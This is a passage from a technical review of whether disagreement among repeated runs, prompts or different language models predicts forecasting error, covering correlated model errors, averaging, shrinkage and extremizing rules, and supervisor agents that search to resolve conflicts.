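The four forecast periods overlap, so one market-wide movement could affect several batches. Ramdowar's intervals account for the choice of assets but not the choice of period. He chose the analyses after a first look at the data. He also founded the company that develops iPulse AI, though his commercial interest would more naturally favor the opposite finding, that agreement among the platform's advisors deserves trust.

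Agreement about direction gave a second misleading result. When at least six of the seven prompts predicted the same direction, the sign of the council's average was right 53.2% of the time, compared with 44.1% when fewer agreed. But the average can have the opposite sign from the majority. If five prompts predict +1% and two predict −5%, the average is −0.7%. When Ramdowar scored the majority direction instead, accuracy with lower agreement rose to 54.3% and the advantage of high agreement disappeared, which suggests that agreement had mainly indicated when the average and the majority had the same sign.

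These are predictions of returns rather than probabilities, and spread can be more useful for returns because assets with the same expected return can differ in risk. But risk can also affect a probability. If returns follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the chance of a rise above 20% is about 8% at the average volatility of the lowest quarter in the table and about 25% at that of the highest. The spread of return forecasts could help someone estimate this chance, but only if they had not already looked at the price history.

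Disagreement between models does not always track risk in this way. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models rated company earnings calls on thirteen measures. Calls with more varied ratings were not followed by significantly greater disagreement among analysts, larger analyst errors or more variable returns. The models were rating text rather than forecasting, but the result shows that disagreement can come largely from the models' own rating tendencies, even when real uncertainty varies from case to case.

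### Disagreement among economists

Economists have long used disagreement among forecasters as a stand-in for uncertainty about inflation or growth. Ramdowar cites the main objection, which Lahiri and Sheng set out in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2010. Part of each forecaster's error is individual, and part comes from later events that affect everyone, such as a jump in oil prices. Disagreement reveals only the individual part:

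uncertainty = disagreement + variance of future common shocks

Suppose inflation forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and common shocks have a standard deviation of 1.0. The total uncertainty is √(0.3² + 1.0²), or 1.04 points, more than three times the disagreement among forecasts. If the standard deviation of the shocks is only 0.2, the total falls to 0.36, and disagreement is a reasonable estimate of it.

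Disagreement can still rank periods correctly by uncertainty if the common shocks are about equally large in all of them. The ranking fails when the size of the shocks varies independently of disagreement, for example when forecasters agree just before a crisis. Glas found in 2020 that the link between disagreement and uncertainty depends on the forecasting situation and on how researchers measure the two.

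The link can be weak, as in a survey of experts by the European Central Bank. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) compares forecast errors in periods of higher-than-usual disagreement with errors in other periods. For forecasts one quarter ahead, errors were larger when disagreement was high, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.061). For two quarters ahead, the estimated effect was about a third as large and far from significant (p = 0.341). Lahiri and Sheng's model would predict a weaker link at the longer horizon, because more shocks that affect all forecasters can arrive in that time, but these two estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

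For a yes-or-no event, the uncertainty that remains after all research corresponds to the common shock, and agreement among runs does not show how large it is.

### Ensembles of river forecasts

Spread can rank errors well and still greatly understate their size. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten neural networks to predict the daily flow of rivers in 269 catchments in western Canada. The networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values and the order in which they saw the data. The researchers then compared the spread of the ten predictions with the actual errors from 2013 to 2022, using the ratio

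*R* = standard deviation of the errors / (spread × √(11/10))

This is essentially the inverse of the meteorologists' spread-skill ratio. The factor √(11/10) corrects for there being only ten networks. If the real river behaved like an eleventh network, *R* would be 1.

Instead, *R* was 2.1 on days when the networks predicted the lowest flows and 4.3 when they predicted the highest. It reached 17.9 for flows above anything in a river's training record. This figure is somewhat inflated, because selecting days with extreme flows also selects days when the forecast was too low. But the discrepancy also grew when Gallant and Wilson grouped days by predicted flow, which avoids this problem.

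Across most of the range, errors grew as the 1.3 power of the spread, so errors were about 2.5 times as large when the spread doubled. Multiplying every spread by the same number would therefore not make the spreads match the errors, because a multiplier that suited ordinary days would be too small for floods.

The ranking was much better. Gallant and Wilson removed the days with the largest spread and measured the typical error on the rest. They then did the same for the days with the highest predicted flow. The table gives the typical error on the remaining days as a percentage of the error on all days.

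| Days removed | By spread | By predicted flow | By actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all days | 29% | 35% | 14% |
| 50% of all days | 7.5% | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% of the highest-flow days | 61% | 67% | 21% |
| 50% of the highest-flow days | 28% | 35% | 6% |

Removing days at random left the error almost unchanged, so spread was a strong signal. But most of that signal was already in the size of the prediction, since high flows are harder to predict. Spread did slightly better than predicted flow in every row, and its advantage was somewhat larger among the high-flow days, where predicted flow varies less. Spread therefore seems to have carried a little extra information of the kind that a comparison at equal mean forecasts would measure.

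The spread was too small partly because errors shared by all ten networks, such as those from faulty rainfall data, do not make their predictions differ. The spread also leaves out variation that no network could predict. Repeated runs of one language model share their training and much of their evidence, so their spread could plausibly be too small as well. Measured flows showed that the river spreads were too small by a factor of two to four. A similar shortfall would be harder to detect in a language model's forecasts because a single yes-or-no outcome does not show how wide the spread should have been.

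### Untested questions

The rise in error with sampling variance could come entirely from the mean forecast, entirely from overconfidence on questions where a language model's runs scatter, or from both. To separate these explanations, a study could take yes-or-no questions with the same mean forecast and compare how often the event happens when the runs agree and when they scatter. No published study appears to have done this. Dai and colleagues' repeated forecasts and outcomes would be enough for a first attempt.

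But their models answered direct prompts, and the spread of forecasts from a scaffold that searches for evidence may behave differently. Murphy used such a scaffold in experiments that shrank forecasts according to their spread, but tested whether the adjustment helps rather than whether events happen at different rates.

There is even less evidence on prompt-to-prompt variance. Ramdowar's study concerns returns, and Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters rather than individual questions. Nobody appears to have shown whether, among yes-or-no questions with the same mean forecast, those whose forecasts change most when the prompt is reworded also have the largest errors.

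There should be enough resolved questions to test this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) samples 3,000 from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The model would need to forecast each question several times, both to measure the spread and to make its score less variable. Alur and colleagues found that with one forecast per question, a system's average score was highly variable even over 1,610 questions.

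The events also have to be new to the model. Fezzi released every reply from six runs on 150 cancer trials, enough for a small test, but the models had probably seen many of the trials before. Given only design details, GPT-5.5 produced the exact registry number for 63% of the 675 trials from which the 150 were drawn. A model that remembers an outcome will tend to repeat the right answer in every run, so a narrow spread would go with small errors for reasons unrelated to forecasting. GPT-5.5's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.647 on 136 trials whose final status appeared after its training data ended, but the repeated runs do not cover those trials.

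## Agreement that comes from shared mistakes

Repeated runs share the model's weights and training data, and often their search results. If the model learned something false, or its searches keep returning the same misleading article, every run can shift in the same direction without widening the spread. The runs can then agree as closely as they would if the model remembered the outcome.

Different models can also share an input. Good Judgment cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If five models all copied a market price of 40%, they would agree with each other but share any error in that price.

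### How much averaging can remove

Suppose *n* forecasts have errors with the same variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average error = *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

The table shows this as a share of one forecast's variance.

| Forecasts averaged | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
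|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging in a second forecast removes 10% of the variance, and adding the next 98 removes about another 10%. The correlation determines the largest reduction that averaging can achieve, but at any correlation, five forecasts achieve 80% of that reduction and ten achieve 90%.

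Higher correlation also narrows the spread, because the expected variance among the forecasts, with *n* − 1 in the denominator, is *σ*²(1 − *ρ*). Suppose five forecasts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.2, their spread is about 8.9 points and their average has a typical error of 6.0. With a correlation of 0.8, the spread falls to 4.5 points but the average's typical error rises to 9.2, even though the individual forecasts are just as accurate.

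Runs of a single model can be close to the second case. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B, the Brier score fell from 0.158 to 0.143. If the Brier score stands in for the error variance, that drop implies a correlation of about 0.89 between the runs' errors. Averaging unlimited runs would then lower the score only to 0.141.

### Three models on the same questions

Using models from different companies may not avoid this problem, because their errors can also be strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model read the question and its background and replied with only a number. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (*p* − *y*) and correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlation was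 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise", worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula above gives an even lower figure of 1.18. But part of the correlation is arithmetic, because both errors in a pair contain the same outcome *y*. If one forecaster always says 30% and another always says 40%, the second error is always 10 points higher than the first, so their correlation is 1. If 30% of events happen and two forecasters pick unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors still have a correlation of 0.84.

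A fairer comparison is with forecasters who have some skill but share no mistakes, so that their forecasts are unrelated once the outcome is known. If they are also calibrated, apart from a constant bias, the correlation of their errors is

√(*V*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>2</sub>) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

where *q* is the share of events that happen and *V* is a forecaster's Brier score minus its squared bias. For Spiro's models, *V* is between 0.156 and 0.169. If 30% of the events happened, roughly the usual share on Metaculus, the formula gives an average correlation of 0.77, the same as the measured one. At 40% it gives 0.68.

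The models may still have made shared mistakes. They were imperfectly calibrated, and overconfidence would lower the correlation expected from arithmetic alone, so shared mistakes would have to account for more of the observed 0.77. But the 0.77 alone is not enough to establish that the models shared any mistakes. Spiro also repeated the analysis without 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The correlation was still 0.78, but the models' errors on each remaining question were still calculated from the same outcome.

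The comparison with people has the same weakness. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, which covered other tasks. On yes-or-no questions where the event happens 30% of the time, two calibrated people with Brier scores of 0.12 and no shared mistakes would still have an error correlation of 0.57.

Spiro's figures also imply that the models disagreed considerably. Their Brier scores were 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Together with the biases and correlations, these scores imply that the average of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150, better than Claude alone. The ambiguity decomposition then gives a typical spread across the three models of about 16 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a single oracle.

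The models' average errors are better evidence of shared mistakes. GPT-4o overestimated the chance of yes by 12 points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging their estimates leaves a bias of 11 points. The bias varied by topic, from 7 points on geopolitics to 25 on technology. On technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the Metaculus community also overestimated by 25 points, so the models may have learned this optimism from what people wrote. However, there were only 16 such questions.

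One could test for shared mistakes more directly by correlating the models' forecasts separately among events that happened and events that did not. One could also subtract the community's forecast, instead of the outcome, from each model's forecast, since the community's Brier score was much better, at 0.084. Even then, some of the correlation would come from models reading the same evidence correctly. Two ideal forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though neither had made a mistake.

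Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this difficulty, because two models can both be wrong and still choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of standard tests. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. The rate was about two points higher when the same company had made both models, and it rose with the models' accuracy. Choosing the best models from several companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems.

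### Choosing five forecasts from five models

If models share mistakes to different degrees, a user who can run only five forecasts must choose which models to use. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, studied this choice on the 113 yes-or-no questions from the spring 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained on other forecasting questions. Each model forecast every question three times.

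The researchers then scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. They used Metaculus's baseline score, which gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty in the right outcome. The best combination had two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

To measure how much each member mattered, they compared this team with the best one that left the member out. Excluding Grok worsened the score by about 1.7 points per question, and excluding the trained model worsened it by about 0.6. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini made a difference of less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other. Grok ranked only third when the models forecast alone, but its probabilities differed more from those of the other leading models.

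Being different is not useful in itself, since a model that added 20 points to every forecast would also differ from the others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes useful diversity, meaning weakly correlated errors, from mere spread among the estimates. The five models in Aitchison and colleagues' study had similar scores, which makes Grok's differences more likely to be useful. The ambiguity decomposition guarantees that when models have equal Brier scores, a larger spread makes their average more accurate.

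The exact ranking is much less certain. The study gives no confidence intervals, and it used the same questions to pick the best of 101 teams and to measure their advantage. A single question could account for Grok's contribution. Suppose the other four forecasts in a team are 5% and Grok's is 80%, which raises the average from 5% to 20%. If the event happens, the team gains 200 points on that question, or 1.8 points per question across all 113.

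The limit of three forecasts per model also ruled out single-model teams, so the search could not show that a mixed team beats five runs of the best model. In a separate, more informative comparison, mixing the three-run averages of GPT-5 and Gemini improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7. These mixtures used more runs than a single model's average, which probably explains some of the gain. But the mixture of GPT-5 and Gemini had extra runs too, so the larger gain from the trained model suggests that variety also helped.

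### When weaker members dilute stronger ones

A different model can still make the average worse if it is much less accurate. Ignoring bias, averaging two forecasters equally improves on the better one only if

*r*² + 2*ρr* < 3

where *r* is the weaker forecaster's typical error divided by the stronger one's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the weaker forecaster can have at most 23% more error variance. At a correlation of 0.2, it can have up to 138% more.

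Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested pairs of weaker models on questions from ForecastBench. They arranged 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and compared 1,121 pairs with the strongest single model in each group. A simple average of two weaker models beat both of them in 66% of cases, but matched or beat the strongest model in only 6%. With weights fitted on separate data, the share that matched or beat the strongest model rose to 28%, and 11 of the 16 groups had at least one such pair. Combinations of three models succeeded in 12 groups, and combinations of four or five in 11.

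Metaculus's tournaments show the effect of adding many weaker forecasters. The ten bots that nearly matched the professionals in summer 2026 scored −0.26 per question against them, but Wilson reports a score of −12.08 for a team of all 274 bots. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so on average the top ten gave the outcome about 0.3% less probability than the professionals did, and the full team gave it about 11% less.

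In the spring tournament, the best bot scored −4.51 on its own, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that larger teams did worse, until performance leveled off at about 50 bots. Combining a few good bots seems to have helped, although the differences among small teams were noisy. Each larger team added bots with worse records, so these results do not show what would happen with 274 equally good ones. Many bots were also similar in design. Metaculus ran 65 of the spring entries, all with the same prompt but with different models or search services.

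In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) found little benefit from combining models, even in small groups. They had models compare 30 live Kickstarter projects in pairs and used the results to rank the projects by how much money they would raise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual order. Combining the three best models gave a lower correlation, as did combining all of them. Combining Gemini and GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

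Csaszar and colleagues compared the combinations with the model that turned out to be best, which a user could not have identified in advance. When they repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the models' performance in the two rounds correlated at only about 0.54. Peng and colleagues also chose the strongest model after seeing the test results. An average can be a sensible choice when nobody knows which model will win, even if it loses to the eventual winner. Metaculus avoided this problem in its spring comparison by selecting the bots on separate questions.

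Voting can fail for the same reasons as averaging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a correct minority could easily lose the vote.

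### What disagreement between models can reveal

Suppose a forecast's error has three independent parts. One is common to all models, one is specific to a model and appears in all its runs, and one changes from run to run. Their variances are 60, 30 and 10 squared percentage points. The table compares two ways of using five forecasts, assuming the models are equally accurate.

| | Five runs of one model | One run each of five models |
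|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average error | 60 + 30 + 10/5 = 92 | 60 + 30/5 + 10/5 = 68 |
| Typical error of the average, in points | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Expected spread, in points | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Using five models reduces the error, and the spread of their estimates now reflects the model-specific part of it. Because the spread still doesn't reflect the error that the models share, even this larger spread is smaller than the typical error of the average.

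When a model repeats the same mistake on a question with a known answer, disagreement with other models can expose it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a small group of similarly sized open models is enough to identify such mistakes reliably.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares majority votes by diverse groups of models with votes by equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they left 5.5 more questions unanswered per 100, which resulted in 4.3 fewer wrong answers and 1.2 fewer right ones. On that test, disagreement between models was more useful for detecting possible mistakes than for finding the right answer.

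For forecasts, it also matters whether the models were given different evidence. Aitchison and colleagues searched once and gave every model the results, so disagreement between the models could not show that the search had missed a decisive document. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting how much evidence the agents share as well as how diverse their models are. It also cites a study in which discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models but not of groups of copies of one model.

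A small experiment can separate the two sources of disagreement. Suppose two models each forecast the same event from the results of two separate searches:

| | Search 1 | Search 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 50% |
| Model B | 32% | 52% |

The models nearly agree when given the same material, so their disagreement comes from the evidence, and comparing the two sets of documents may resolve it. If Model A had given 30% after both searches and Model B 50%, the cause would be how the models interpret evidence or their usual biases. Repeated runs of Model A on the first search alone would have revealed neither problem.

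A gap between models can reflect a usual difference in their bias rather than doubt about the event. In Spiro's data, Gemini overestimated the chance of yes by 7 points more than Claude on average, so a Gemini forecast 7 points above Claude's on a new question would be normal. A 25-point gap, or one with Claude higher, would be more informative. But comparing the models with each other would not have revealed the 11-point overestimate in their average forecast, which Spiro could measure only because the questions had resolved.

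## Using spread to improve a forecast

A forecasting system might use spread to improve a forecast, although spread cannot reveal a mistake that every run shares. The system can average the runs, move the average towards or away from 50%, or investigate why the runs disagree. If the size of the spread holds usable information, a method that responds to it should beat one that treats every question alike.

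### Averaging the runs

Averaging a model's estimates across runs removes the differences between them without using the size of those differences. Alur and colleagues tested averaging on 498 ForecastBench questions, with ten runs per question.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest runs | 0.1142 |
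| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |

The mean of the runs scored 0.0042 better than a single run. By the ambiguity decomposition, this gain should roughly equal the average variance of the runs, which implies a typical spread of about 6.5 percentage points.

Averaging five runs removes 80% of the run-to-run variance, so a mean of five would have scored about 0.1145, and a mean of unlimited runs about 0.1135. Alur and colleagues also found diminishing gains on 1,610 questions from prediction markets, using groups of different sizes drawn from 50 forecasts per question. The score improved sharply from one run to five, but only slightly from five to fifteen.

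In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, which describes the forecaster with the belief record, Murphy (2026) found a similar pattern on 400 other ForecastBench questions. Murphy reports accuracy as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Averaging three runs raised the index by 0.9 points over a single run. Two more runs, at about 12 cents each, added only 0.1 points.

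The median and the trimmed mean give less weight to outlying runs, which would help if outliers were usually wrong. Alur and colleagues found that neither made a noticeable difference. Murphy found that the median scored 0.4 points below an average of the runs' log-odds, a statistically significant gap. On the WorldAtlas question, trimming would have discarded the run at 0.28, which was the most accurate of the five.

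### Moving the average towards 50%

Murphy's shrinkage rule uses the size of the spread directly. It averages the runs' log-odds, multiplies the result by a factor *α*, and converts it back to a probability. The factor is

*α* = max(*f*, 1 − *cs*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds. The constant *c* sets how quickly the factor falls as the runs disagree, and *f* is the smallest factor allowed. A factor of 1 leaves the average alone, and a factor of 0 turns every forecast into 50%.

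Murphy also derives a Bayesian version. It assumes that each run's log-odds equal an underlying value for the question plus random noise with variance *σ*². The underlying values in turn vary around a prior, with variance *τ*². The prior is the market price or the base rate if one exists, and otherwise 50%. The best estimate then gives the average of *K* runs a weight of

*α* = *Kτ*²/(*Kτ*² + *σ*²)

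and gives the prior the remaining 1 − *α*. This resembles James–Stein estimation, a classic statistical method that reduces the total error of many estimates by moving them all towards a common center.

The table applies both versions to the two invented sets of runs that average 0.60, with *c* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2 and *τ*² = 1.

| | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 |
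| Spread in log-odds | 0.16 | 1.71 |
| Average of the log-odds, as a probability | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| After the simple rule | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| After the Bayesian rule, prior of 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After the Bayesian rule, market price of 30% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

If there were 50 runs as scattered as the wide set, the Bayesian weight on the runs would rise from 0.63 to 0.94, because the average of 50 runs is much more precise. But the simple rule would shrink the forecast by the same amount as before, so it suits a program whose scattered runs indicate overconfidence that more runs would not remove.

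Murphy chose *f* and *c* by cross-validation, which tests settings on data left out when choosing them. Murphy used five runs on each of the 400 questions, which covered 791 events because some questions had several resolution dates. The best setting was *f* = 1, or no shrinkage. A later analysis without market prices, which left out whole questions rather than single events, gave the same result. On the 113 Metaculus questions from spring 2025, however, Murphy reports that shrinking towards 50% helped, and suggests that it is useful where runs vary a lot.

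The ForecastBench result is evidence against a large benefit from this rule, but it is weaker evidence that the spread carries no information. One reason is that *α* cannot exceed 1. If the averages were too cautious, and the ideal factor was 1.6 when the runs agreed and 1.2 when they did not, the spread would be informative, but the best setting available would still be 1 for every question. But Murphy found that recalibrating this forecaster against known outcomes hardly changed its accuracy, so its averages were probably not that cautious overall.

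The rule may also have done worse because it measures spread in log-odds. Five runs that give 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 are close together as probabilities, but their log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.72. With *c* = 0.3, the rule would nearly double the forecast, from 4% to 8%. ForecastBench includes questions whose answer is almost always no, such as whether armed conflict in a country will increase tenfold. A rule based on the spread in probabilities would barely change those forecasts, so it could do better.

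A run that fails for technical reasons can cause unnecessary shrinkage too. Murphy's program counts a run that times out as 0.50. If the other four runs all give 0.95, the spread is 18 percentage points even though the completed runs all agreed. About 0.6% of runs in Murphy's experiments timed out or returned no usable number, which would affect about 3% of questions with five runs each.

The sample was also small for this purpose. Suppose 100 of the 400 questions had a mean forecast of 0.60 and widely scattered runs, and such events actually happened half the time. Moving those forecasts to 0.50 would improve their expected Brier score by 0.01. But luck in the outcomes would give the measured improvement a standard error of about 0.01 as well, so the original forecasts would score better about one time in six. Real conditions were probably less favorable, because the belief record had already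 made most spreads small and five runs give only a rough estimate of each.

### Moving the average away from 50%

Forecasters can also have good reason to move an average forecast further from 50%, which statisticians call extremizing. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the estimate to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would arrive at 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is only 70%. If both analysts had found the same evidence, 70% would be right.

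Peng and colleagues trace this argument to 2014 work by Baron and colleagues. Satopää and colleagues later related the right amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information differs. Baron and colleagues gave a second reason to extremize, which is that people tend to state probabilities too close to the middle of the scale. This reason can apply to a single forecaster.

The first argument supports moving the average away from the forecasters' shared starting point, which may not be 50%. If two analysts start from a base rate of 20% and each moves to 40% on independent evidence, the combined estimate should be 64%. Extremizing their average away from 50% would instead push it below 40%. The difference matters when most questions resolve no, as 78% did in the spring 2025 Metaculus set.

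The spread cannot show whether the runs had different evidence. Five runs may all return 70% after reading the same article or after finding five unrelated facts. The spread is zero in both cases, but only the second case justifies a more extreme forecast. Runs that search independently, like those of Alur and colleagues, fall in between because they can find different documents but share a model and probably most of the important news.

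Alur and colleagues extremized by multiplying the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022. This moves 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.80 to 0.92, but leaves 0.50 unchanged. On the 498 questions, the plain mean had a Brier score of 0.1140. Applying the factor to the average of the log-odds improved the score to 0.1085, and applying it to the mean probability improved it to 0.1076. The improvement was larger than that from averaging ten runs. Most of it came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, because forecasts near 0.5 hardly change and those near 0 or 1 have little room to improve.

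The factor was fixed in advance, not fitted to the test questions. Fitting the correction on the same benchmark, with each question left out in turn, improved the score only slightly more than the fixed factor did, to 0.1071. Fitting it on an older set of questions gave a score of 0.1104, still better than no correction.

The improvement probably has more to do with caution shared by every run, which averaging cannot correct, than with independent evidence. Alur and colleagues print part of a run on whether César Cielo would keep the world record for the 50-meter freestyle. The model calculated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast to 97% as a hedge against unlikely events.

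A comparison with people also suggests that pooling independent evidence is not the main reason extremizing helps. If it were, superforecasters should have needed a larger factor than the AI system, since they presumably differ more in what they know than runs of one model do. But the best factor was 1.72 for the median of a group of superforecasters and 2.27 for the AI system. Applying √3 to single runs would test this more directly. If it helped a single run as much as an average, pooling evidence could not be the explanation.

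Other models need the opposite correction. The forecasts that Dai and colleagues collected were too extreme, so multiplying their log-odds by √3 would have made them worse. The √3 rule moves a forecast of 0.70 to 0.81, which improves the expected Brier score by about 0.013 if such events happen 81% of the time, but worsens it by the same amount if they happen 70% of the time. A developer therefore needs to check the factor against the model's own forecasts on resolved questions.

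Peng and colleagues fitted such corrections to pairs of different models. They multiplied each model's log-odds by a weight learned from other questions and added the results. Because the weights do not have to sum to 1, this can move the combined forecast away from 50% or toward it. The combined forecast had a better Brier score than either model alone in 91% of the 1,121 pairs, compared with 61% for a plain average of the log-odds. But each pair used the same weights for every question, so the improvement did not come from treating disagreement as a warning.

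Peng and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Douven with 15 models, in which learned methods of combining forecasts beat the classical ones and disagreement between models was an important source of the gain. The learned methods may have used disagreement as a signal. But ordinary averaging also relies on disagreement to improve a forecast, so the experiment does not settle whether the size of the disagreement is useful.

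A better test would combine shrinking and extremizing in one rule, with a factor of *d* − *cs* that can be above or below 1. The term *d* corrects for the forecasts' general caution or overconfidence, and *c* sets how much that correction changes with the spread, *s*. If the best value of *c* on new questions is zero, the spread doesn't improve a rule of this form. The ten runs that Alur and colleagues collected on each question would allow a first attempt.

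### Investigating the disagreement

Alur and colleagues' system also includes a supervisor, a further AI agent that tries to settle disagreements instead of adjusting for them. It works as follows:

1. The supervisor reads the reasoning behind all ten forecasts and identifies where they conflict, for example over the base rate.
2. It writes and runs new searches to settle those conflicts, often by looking up a base rate or checking a claim from one of the runs.
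3. It gives a revised forecast and rates its confidence that the revision is in the right direction as high, medium or low.
4. The system uses the revision only if the confidence is high. Otherwise it keeps the mean of the ten runs.

They compared this supervisor with two that could not search. One had to choose the best of the ten forecasts, and the other could write a new forecast after reading them all.

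| Method | Brier score | Questions where it beat all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 | 3.8% |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 | |
| Supervisor that only reads | 0.1168 | 0.6% |
| Supervisor that picks one run | 0.1191 | 0% |

When the model read the runs without searching, its forecast was worse than their simple average. Alur and colleagues examined the reasoning and found that the model gave too much weight to outlying opinions. A run that differs from nine others may contain an important finding or a mistake, and the model apparently could not distinguish the two without checking.

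The supervisor that searched did slightly better than the estimated 0.1135 for averaging unlimited runs, so its improvement probably did not come just from removing more run-to-run variance. It also beat all ten runs on about 19 questions, compared with about three for the supervisor that only read. Averaging can never beat every run on a yes-or-no question, because the average cannot be closer to the right answer than the most accurate run. New evidence from the searches is a plausible explanation.

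The advantage over the mean is still only 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues do not report a significance test for it. Their published tests for other comparisons account for the choice of questions but not for variation between runs. That variation can matter even with 498 questions, since the single-run baseline scored 0.1182 in the averaging experiment and 0.1199 in the supervisor experiment. A mean of ten runs should vary less, but an advantage of 0.0015 is small enough that the experiment needs repeating.

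It is also unclear whether the supervisor helps after extremizing. The full system, with both the supervisor and the √3 correction, scored 0.1076, the same score that Alur and colleagues give for correcting the mean of the runs. Either the supervisor's advantage disappeared after the correction, or the two figures describe the same forecasts.

Murphy tried a related method, in which a language model combined the runs, and reports that it did worse than their plain mean. The two systems used different models, and Murphy's runs usually agreed closely, so a supervisor had less disagreement to resolve. Still, adding a supervisor does not seem to guarantee a better forecast.

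The WorldAtlas question shows what a supervisor could add. The table compares several ways of using the forecasts from the five runs, which had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The site did not make the change, so lower forecasts score better.

| Method | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the mean's log-odds by √3 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Use the mean | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Halve the mean's log-odds | 0.54 | 0.29 |
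| Move all the way to 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Use the run that considered the static maps | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Shrinking helps here, but it cannot take the forecast below 50%. If each run had been the same distance from 0.57 but on the opposite side, the standard deviation would still have been 0.20. The outlier would then have been at 0.86, and following it would have been a serious mistake.

The reasoning in the five runs was more useful than the numbers. WorldAtlas had already changed the title of another article, which was evidence for yes. But in the run that gave 0.28, the model estimated that sites with static maps take one to three years to update, and the deadline was just over five months after the president's order. That estimate would have justified a forecast well below 0.28.

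A supervisor could turn this disagreement into a research question, such as how long WorldAtlas took to redraw its maps after earlier name changes. If it took two years, the forecast should fall sharply, but if it took two weeks, the supervisor could reject the outlier. Someone who saw only the standard deviation of 0.20 would not know what to look up.

Murphy chose this example after the outcome was known, so it does not show how often the outlying run is right. But the experiments by Jiang and by Yuan and colleagues, which covered many questions, also suggest that the reasons behind a disagreement are more informative than its size.

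The size of the spread could still help decide which questions to send to a supervisor. Alur and colleagues ran their supervisor on every question and did not report whether it helped more when the runs had disagreed. A developer could test this by using the supervisor only on the quarter of questions with the widest spread and comparing the improvement with that from a random quarter. The developer should also try the quarter with mean forecasts closest to 50%, because those forecasts have more room for improvement even when the runs agree.

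## How to report an AI forecast and its variance

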